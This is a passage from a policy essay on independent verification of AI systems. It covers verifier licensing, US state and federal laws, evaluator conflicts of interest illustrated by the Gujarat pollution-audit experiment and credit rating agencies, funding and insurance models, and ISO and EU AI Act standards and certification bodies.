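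The procedure's weak point is its speed. Every update requires a new review, and Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. A plan, an access dispute, a company response and a retest could easily take longer than that. A quicker review of only the changes would help, but small changes to a model can have unexpected effects.

### Dividing the roles

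Kalkar and colleagues spread these jobs over many bodies, according to four principles.

| Principle | Division of roles |
|---|---|
| Findings are evidence, not verdicts | Verifiers report what they found; regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about it |
| Those who set rules do not apply them | Legislators choose which uses need verification, and standards bodies define good practice; neither evaluates systems |
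| Those who apply rules do not police themselves | A designation body reviews verifiers, certification bodies assess individual evaluators, and separate bodies settle disputes |
| Those who pay do not control the evaluation | Companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator assigns and pays verifiers |

Under the first principle, private bodies have much less power than in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, where private regulators could impose requirements on the companies that hire them and, with the government's permission, collect fines. An IVO could only report that the tutor marks some pupils unfairly, and a public authority or the school would decide whether to stop using it. This keeps decisions about acceptable risk with people the public can hold to account, but a damning finding may not lead to any action.

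Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the supporting bodies do not yet exist or have no authority over AI verification. They also describe a small pool of qualified evaluators who often know each other and the staff of the companies they evaluate. A separate panel for disputed findings is less reassuring if its members share friends and opinions with the first verifier, or compete with it for work.

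### State and federal laws

California, Connecticut and Illinois have passed laws on AI verifiers or auditors, and two federal proposals would go further. Kalkar and colleagues compared these laws and proposals as of October 2026, and their comparison is the source for the table's details on the Illinois law and the federal proposals.

| | Status | Who designates verifiers | Is verification compulsory? | Risks covered | Legal protection |
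|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; rules due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No | Risks of AI systems and models generally | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by January 2029 | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | No, but auditors must register | Compliance with state law | None in the official digest |
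| Connecticut pilot | Law; October 2027 to March 2031 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Injury, property damage, privacy and other harms | "Evidentiary support" for verified companies in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Nobody; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Catastrophic | None listed |
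| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months for very large frontier developers | Catastrophic | None listed |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Proposes audits twice a year | Catastrophic | Immunity for verifiers, except for wilful misconduct |

No enacted law adopts all of Hadfield and Clark's model. Illinois requires audits but has no licensing body. California and Connecticut will designate verifiers, but companies do not have to use them. The pending federal FRONTIER AI Act comes closest, since it combines licensed verifiers with a duty to undergo assessment. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

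California's SB 813 initially offered developers much more. In the early draft, the attorney general would have designated the private certifiers. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, the organisation that proposed it.

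Legislators later dropped that presumption, along with a plan, described by the California State Assembly, for a state commission to write both a minimum standard and a stricter one. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. This fits the principle that findings are evidence, and it protects people harmed by a certified system.

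It also leaves companies with less reason to volunteer. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies "opt in" because verification earns them public trust and legal clarity. California now offers only a little legal clarity, so its scheme relies mostly on customers who care about verification. Panellists at Fathom's workshop thought industry demand was still too weak.

SB 813 departs from Kalkar and colleagues' principles in other ways. The Government Operations Agency will write the criteria for designation and decide who meets them. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The verifier could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

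Legislators weakened AB 1405 as well. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final law, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not have interests in a company that would compromise their independence, and the state can remove those who break the rules from the registry. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. Even a registry is fairly expensive, as the state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

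Connecticut is the clearest test of whether licensing gives the public a say over risk. Hadfield and Clark want the government to set the outcomes. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) instead has each applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements and targets it will use. The state can approve up to five verifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill, and it will have the pilot evaluated. Letting applicants propose different standards is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but unless officials are willing to reject weak proposals, private organisations will decide how much risk the public should accept.

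The Great American AI Act would give the verifiers themselves immunity for everything short of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because small organisations might refuse to examine frontier models if one missed fault could bankrupt them. But this immunity is very broad and would cover even careless verifiers. Hadfield and Clark count a similar protection among the reasons that credit rating agencies failed. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, so verifiers with this immunity could replace stricter state schemes.

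### Frontier models or everyday uses

Kalkar and colleagues object that lawmakers are designing verification for frontier developers and catastrophes, while most people will encounter AI in a school, a clinic or a job application. They point to a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that killed 50 or more people or caused $1 billion in damage. A hiring system that unfairly rejects thousands of people would not meet that threshold.

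They also worry that frontier developers will shape the whole field, including what evaluators learn to measure. A school choosing an AI tutor needs to know how it affects pupils, which a low score for bioweapons risk doesn't show. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. Some of these researchers work on testing AI in real-world use and would benefit from a broader system, but the gap they describe is real.

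There is still a good case for starting with frontier models. They might help cause a pandemic, which no court could undo, whereas a court can compensate someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejected. A fault in a frontier model can also spread to every product built on it. Many everyday uses already fall under regulators for health, finance or employment, and Kalkar and colleagues themselves think that existing rules or a developer's own tests are sometimes enough. For example, they would require independent verification of a model when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

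Catastrophic risks are severe enough to justify compulsory testing, but that doesn't make a licensed market the best way to provide it. Such a market works best when verifiers have many customers and the government can measure their results. Hiring software meets both conditions, and officials can compare how systems treat thousands of similar applicants to see which verifiers approve unfair systems. Frontier AI has few developers, and the disasters that matter most are too rare to expose a bad verifier. Licensed competition may therefore be better suited to the everyday uses that the federal proposals leave out, with a public body employing its own testers for frontier AI. Connecticut's pilot is the best chance to test this because it covers ordinary injuries and privacy harms, though it depends on whatever funding the state makes available.

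## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

A verifier that hopes for repeat business has a reason to go easy on its client. Any evaluation body can face similar pressure, however good its methods are. The pressure depends on who pays the evaluator and, even more, on who chooses it.

### What honesty costs an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault in a client's system and must either report it or pass the system anyway. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

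If the evaluator reports the fault, it loses the client with probability q, and with the client goes future profit V. If it passes the system, someone discovers the false pass with probability d. Discovery costs the evaluator a penalty L, which includes fines, a lost licence and damage to its reputation. Honest reporting pays when:

dL ≥ qV

Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profit to an evaluation firm, a harsh verdict has a 50% chance of driving the client away, and a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered. Honesty then costs the firm 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million, on average. To outweigh that, the penalty for a false pass would have to exceed $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million. A firm worth $5 million cannot lose $20 million, so the threat of such a fine would not be enough to keep it honest.

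A smaller penalty is enough when a false pass is more likely to be detected. If someone repeats enough of the evaluator's tests to raise d to 0.25, the penalty L need only be $4 million. For catastrophic risks, however, a false pass may be discovered only after a disaster that will probably never happen. If d is 0.005, the penalty has to reach $200 million. If the client cannot choose its evaluator, q falls to zero and any penalty is enough.

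The model assumes evaluators care only about money, but many would report the fault regardless. Those evaluators lose clients to more lenient rivals, so a market can become lenient without any firm lowering its standards. The model also ignores effort: an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on what it reports can save money by skipping the tests, so someone still has to check its work.

### The Gujarat experiment

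The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

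*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest carried on as before.

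Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

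The colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

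The new rules cut these false passes by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the plants assigned to them than about those that had hired them. So better auditors signing up for the new system cannot explain the result.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the economists belong, describes this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, mainly because they released less pollution into water. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

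Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit. For readings under 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so accurate audits gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to pollute less.

### What carries over to AI

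The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks each contributed. In the model, random assignment lowers q, back-checks raise d, and a higher fee increases what an auditor loses if the regulator strikes it off. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another, since an auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the readings. The clearest evidence about a single part is that reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus's introduction.

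Gujarat later adopted only some of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But as of 2019, officials still reviewed the audit reports themselves and did not send anyone to repeat the measurements, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the study. The experiment did not test this partial version. Regulators in Andhra Pradesh and Odisha considered similar schemes but kept their old rules.

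The finding about incentives probably applies to AI, but parts of the emissions testing system would be hard to copy. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. Someone can recheck a claimed weakness in an AI system's safeguards in much the same way, but they can't recheck a judgement that the system poses little catastrophic risk like this.

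Random assignment also requires enough evaluators. In the first year, 42 audit firms served the plants in the experiment, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model in depth. An evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, so frequent reassignment would waste effort. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year.

The Gujarat regulator was also willing to act, and had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Most AI evaluators report to nobody with comparable powers, and an honest report may change little if the developer expects no consequences.

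### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies and banks that issued the debt. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and many investors relied on those ratings. When the housing market collapsed, the securities plunged in value and the agencies cut their ratings sharply.

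That alone does not prove that the payment system was to blame, because the agencies may have sincerely underestimated the risk. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues help to tell these explanations apart. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

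Neither study was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Still, there is no obvious reason for honest mistakes about risk to increase with the value of a client's business.

Reputation did too little to restrain the agencies, even though each of the few well-known firms that dominated the market had a valuable name to lose. Investors who distrusted one agency had few alternatives, so it might lose little business even after an embarrassing failure. Duflo and colleagues conclude that a concentrated market does not reliably keep ratings honest without oversight.

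The first reforms still let issuers choose their rating agency. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required rating agencies to collect their fees upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a rating it dislikes, but the agency can still lose the issuer's next deal. California's new law on AI verifiers also leaves the choice with developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers under the leading American proposals.

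### Donors and public budgets

The main alternatives differ in who pays and who chooses.

| Source of money | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the developer, by granting access | Removes the fee, but the evaluator can still lose access |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | The government | Cuts q to zero if the law guarantees access |
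| Levy for an overseer | Companies | The company | Raises d and L but leaves q alone |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Companies | The fund's administrator | Cuts q to zero |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The developer chooses the insurer, which can choose evaluators | Makes the insurer pay for its own mistakes |

Philanthropy already supports METR, but METR still depends on developers for access. A developer can also offer jobs to an evaluator's staff.

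Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. One of its questions covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have recently left or may soon join. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job there, yet METR could answer "No" to this question. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

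Ties to a rival of the company being assessed can also bias an evaluator, perhaps towards harshness. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work on that ground. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence on whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for their guideline panels, where a member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

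Evaluators could fix these gaps with longer disclosure periods and recusals, but the influence of donors is harder to remove. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Even a donor with no stake can decide which risks receive money. Dependence on a few donors also makes evaluators more open to criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been criticised for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

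Public funding frees evaluators from relying on developers or donors for money. The UK AI Security Institute does not need OpenAI's money, though it still needs the company's permission to test unreleased models. A government may also want its AI industry to grow, and it can cut the budget of an agency it finds inconvenient. Kalkar and colleagues warn about political shifts, funding restrictions and caps on public salaries. Those caps matter a great deal when AI companies are trying to hire the same engineers.

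Funding more inspections may not be enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report, gives preliminary results from a second part of the Gujarat study. The researchers hired retired officials to help increase government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The report attributes this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

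### Levies and pooled funds

A levy makes companies pay for oversight without giving them control over the money. The United States uses one to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The law requires public companies and brokers to pay the levy. The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies, reviews parts of their audits, and investigates and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, oversees the PCAOB. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

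However, the levy pays only for the overseer. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so an auditor can lose a client over a harsh verdict. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors periodically, which would have given auditors less reason to please any one client, but the 2002 law did not include this requirement. A PCAOB for AI would also need to recognise poor evaluations, which is difficult while there is still no agreement on which methods are good.

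A company can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. For example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an outside expert's review of a financial firm and can appoint the expert itself, while the firm pays.

Kalkar and colleagues propose applying this separation to AI generally, through a compulsory fund. Companies would pay in advance, and would pay more for more complex work. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a testing plan. The fund's administrator would first reject bids with inadequate methods, expertise or security, then compare costs. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator would rotate the work among them or choose competitively. A company could challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

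The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, with no bonus for finding more failures. Such a bonus would encourage exaggeration, unlike the Gujarat bonus, which rewarded accuracy. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

Of these options, the proposal is the closest to the package that worked in Gujarat, so it has the best experimental support. But it moves the choice of evaluator from the company to an administrator, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. A committee that compares bids can favour evaluators who cause little trouble, which would give evaluators a reason to please it. A random draw among qualified bidders would reduce this danger, but not by much if only two or three organisations qualified.

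A compulsory fund also needs a law to create it. A voluntary one would be weak because it would depend on companies' willingness to add money, as Meta's trust for the Oversight Board does. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a partial alternative. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, and committees separate from the sponsors evaluate its research. Public money makes the institute less dependent on industry, but the institute still needs sponsors willing to contribute.

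### Insurers as evaluators

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately. A high premium may drive the developer away, but an insurer gains nothing from keeping a customer whose claims exceed its premiums. The insurer could also hire outside evaluators and, unlike a developer, would have little use for a flattering report.

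Insurers have shaped safety standards before. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still influence building rules across the United States. Car insurers funded an institute whose crash tests have affected vehicle design for decades. As a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains, insurers sometimes value safety more than their customers do. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street.

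For now, insurers are mostly retreating from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites news that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. The few specialist policies available cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI's total cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million. If a disaster caused $1 billion in damage, its insurers would pay less than a third, so they would have little financial reason to prevent the rest. A larger catastrophe could exhaust an insurer's capital.

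Insurers also struggle to price the risk. They often cannot see which models a customer uses or whether the promised safeguards exist, and a fault in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes that insurers who cannot model a technology's risks cannot effectively reward good behaviour. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers to supply the missing information. Insurers would need to choose these verifiers, because the original conflict of interest would return if developers chose them.

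CSIS also recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, similar to the one for American nuclear power. This could persuade insurers to offer more cover, but it would leave taxpayers with the largest losses and weaken insurers' incentive to prevent them. Insurance also depends on liability law, because a developer that never has to compensate its victims has little to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably will not work without liability, although the draft suggested otherwise.

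Compulsory insurance therefore suits everyday harms better than catastrophes. Claims over faulty hiring software, for example, could be frequent enough for insurers to set premiums and small enough for them to pay.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, which would put their own money at risk. The insurer would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research. The companies would have the expertise to spot one another's mistakes and a financial reason to do so. However, they would also share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet, and they would own the insurer that was supposed to judge them. Trout and Dattani work for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products.

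## Existing standards and certification bodies

The European Union has chosen to extend to AI the system of standards, certifiers and accreditors that already covers lifts, toys and medical devices. Most of the evaluators, funds and insurers proposed for AI would have to start from almost nothing. The existing system already has trained auditors and links to regulators, but it was developed for products that change slowly.

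### The accreditation chain

Suppose a company wants to sell a new lift in the EU. The law sets out in general terms what a safe lift must do. A standards body turns this into technical requirements for parts such as the device that stops a falling lift car. A certifier checks the lift against those requirements, and an accreditor has already checked that the certifier is competent and impartial. If the lift later proves dangerous, a public authority can order it off the market.

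No organisation in this chain checks everything. The standards body never examines the lift, the accreditor checks only samples of the certifier's work, and the authority usually acts only after something has gone wrong.

Each EU country has one national accreditation body, a non-profit with public authority. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that to be accredited, certifiers of products must meet ISO/IEC 17065, while auditors of management systems must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1. They add that accreditation for management systems alone does not make a certifier competent to assess the technology. This matters for AI because the best-known AI certificate is for a management system.

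### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to develop or run AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider how they could affect people and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or list requests that a model must refuse.

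Anthropic obtained a certificate for an ISO standard in January 2025. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so Anthropic went to Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the American body ANAB. No law required the certificate, and no regulator had to act on the result.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the auditor first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and reads records to check whether the company follows its procedures. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditor returns at least once a year. If a procedure requires a manager to approve a bias test before each release, for example, the auditor asks to see the approvals for a sample of releases. The company will probably pass if the signed records exist, even if the test was weak. A good auditor would question an obviously unsuitable test but would not normally repeat it or run the model.

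An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lists the organisation, its sites, the standard, the activities covered and the dates of issue and expiry. It means that the organisation's way of managing those activities met the standard, on the evidence the auditor sampled, but not that anyone tested a model. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put a management-system mark on a product, or to use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. Customers who see the certificate on a chatbot company's website may still assume that the chatbot was tested.

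ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is a standard for the auditors themselves. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what an audit team must know about the technology, to the general rules for auditors. It came out six months after Anthropic received its certificate, so the first certifiers started work before the standard for judging them was finished.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in purpose and in how they define risk. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes threats to a company's own goals. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a company that manages its commercial risks well could still harm people.

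### How long a standard takes

An ISO standard usually starts as a proposal from a national standards body. If enough countries support it and promise to send experts, a working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until nobody has a serious objection. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If technical changes are made after that, there is another vote, which lasts eight weeks. The process usually takes about three years.

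The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The committee adopts international standards where they fit and writes its own to support EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC. The standards it writes can have legal force, because once the Commission has cited a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

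The Commission asked for AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The organisations also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

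The first standard, EN 18286, sets out the quality management system that the AI Act requires. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect on October 14 after the Commission accepted it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development that month, including those that deal most directly with the AI system itself, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

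The first usable standard came 41 months after the request. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading AI company releases a model about every two months, which would mean about 20 models in that time, although a standard doesn't have to change with every model. A rule requiring bias tests before release could last for decades, while a fixed set of test questions might be obsolete before the national bodies had voted on it. But a more general rule leaves more decisions to the company and its auditor. A standards body could write the lasting procedure and let another organisation update the tests, though that organisation would then be setting much of the actual requirement.

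In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national arrangements for assessing conformity. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and education now apply from December 2, 2027, a 16-month postponement. Those for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

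### Value questions in technical committees

A technical standard can settle a question that isn't technical. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women meet its requirements. A hiring system that picks exactly the qualified applicants will select 50% of the men and 30% of the women. It fails a standard that requires equal selection rates but passes one that requires equal error rates. Which standard is better depends partly on why fewer women qualified and whether employers should make up for it. Hadfield and Clark would not leave such a choice to engineers. The AI Act requires providers to check their data for bias but doesn't choose a measure of fairness, so JTC 21 could end up choosing one.

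Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee's drafting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It relied on the EU Court of Justice's rulings in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group concluded that the public should also be able to see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings.

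The European Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access to law does not cover drafts and minutes. It said releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. It then listed the checks on the committee. Lawmakers decide the essential requirements, and Commission officials attend the meetings without a vote. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a standard after the Commission accepts it. The EU also pays groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment to take part in standards work. The consumer group, ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year across all fields.

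The Commission answered the charge that industry dominates by citing a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The survey is weak evidence, because the independents may include consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know about. The Commission can't check the survey because it holds no official figures and cannot see the experts' employers. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write drafts, and the Commission itself said the environmental group seemed to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

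The Commission argues more convincingly that it takes engineers who know the industry to turn a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into a requirement that companies can test. That is a good reason to have them on the committee, but not to keep their employers secret. The Commission's checks also do not fully address the hiring example. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law, so elected politicians might never consider a choice between two lawful measures of fairness.

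In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing affiliations would take little effort and would let outsiders check the claim about industry, but the committee would still make the choice.

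### Which systems need a notified body

A notified body is a certifier that an EU country has approved to assess products against EU law. Most providers of AI for the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act can assess their own systems without one. The table follows Jacobs and colleagues' account of the Act, except for general-purpose models.

| AI system | Who assesses it before it goes on the market |
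|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body, with exceptions for police and immigration authorities |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift | Whoever the law on that product requires |
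| AI in vehicles | Nobody under the AI Act; the EU will amend the laws on vehicles |
| General-purpose models | No notified body; the EU AI Office supervises them |

Providers of hiring software therefore assess their own systems. A provider can be exempt from the high-risk rules if its system performs only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural one, and poses no significant risk.

Frontier models are outside the system of notified bodies. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and it pointed developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

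When a notified body does assess an AI system under the Act's own procedure, it examines both the provider's quality management and the technical documentation. It can see training and test data, and it has to run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If nothing else is enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. It also returns for periodic audits and may test the system again then. The certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use, though a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

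Jacobs and colleagues consider it necessary to both test the AI system and audit the company, since a single test won't reveal how the system behaves after it has learned from new data and an audit of the company won't reveal whether the system works. Under self-assessment, no outside body audits the provider's quality management after the system goes on sale. Some older product laws let a notified body examine a product without auditing its maker. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment added an audit of the maker's quality management but dropped the Act's extra checks on technical documentation and testing, so under some product laws a certifier could have approved an AI system by auditing only the company.

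The AI Act also has a gap for medical devices made for a single patient. AI inside a product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside assessment, and most custom-made devices need none. Jacobs and colleagues show that software built to guide one patient's treatment could escape the high-risk rules, even if an error might kill the patient. Lawmakers carried the exemption over from the old law without considering what AI adds to the danger.

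It's unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated for AI. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 35* reproduces the provision that requires the Commission to publish a list of these bodies and the work each may do. Germany, home to several of the largest certifiers, was late to prepare for this work. In July 2026 the association of German TÜV certifiers called for the country to set up its approval process quickly, according to a press release reprinted in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). The postponement gives certifiers more time to hire people who understand AI.

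### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared to the authorities. Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medical products agency found the unapproved gel, and France took the implants off the market. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

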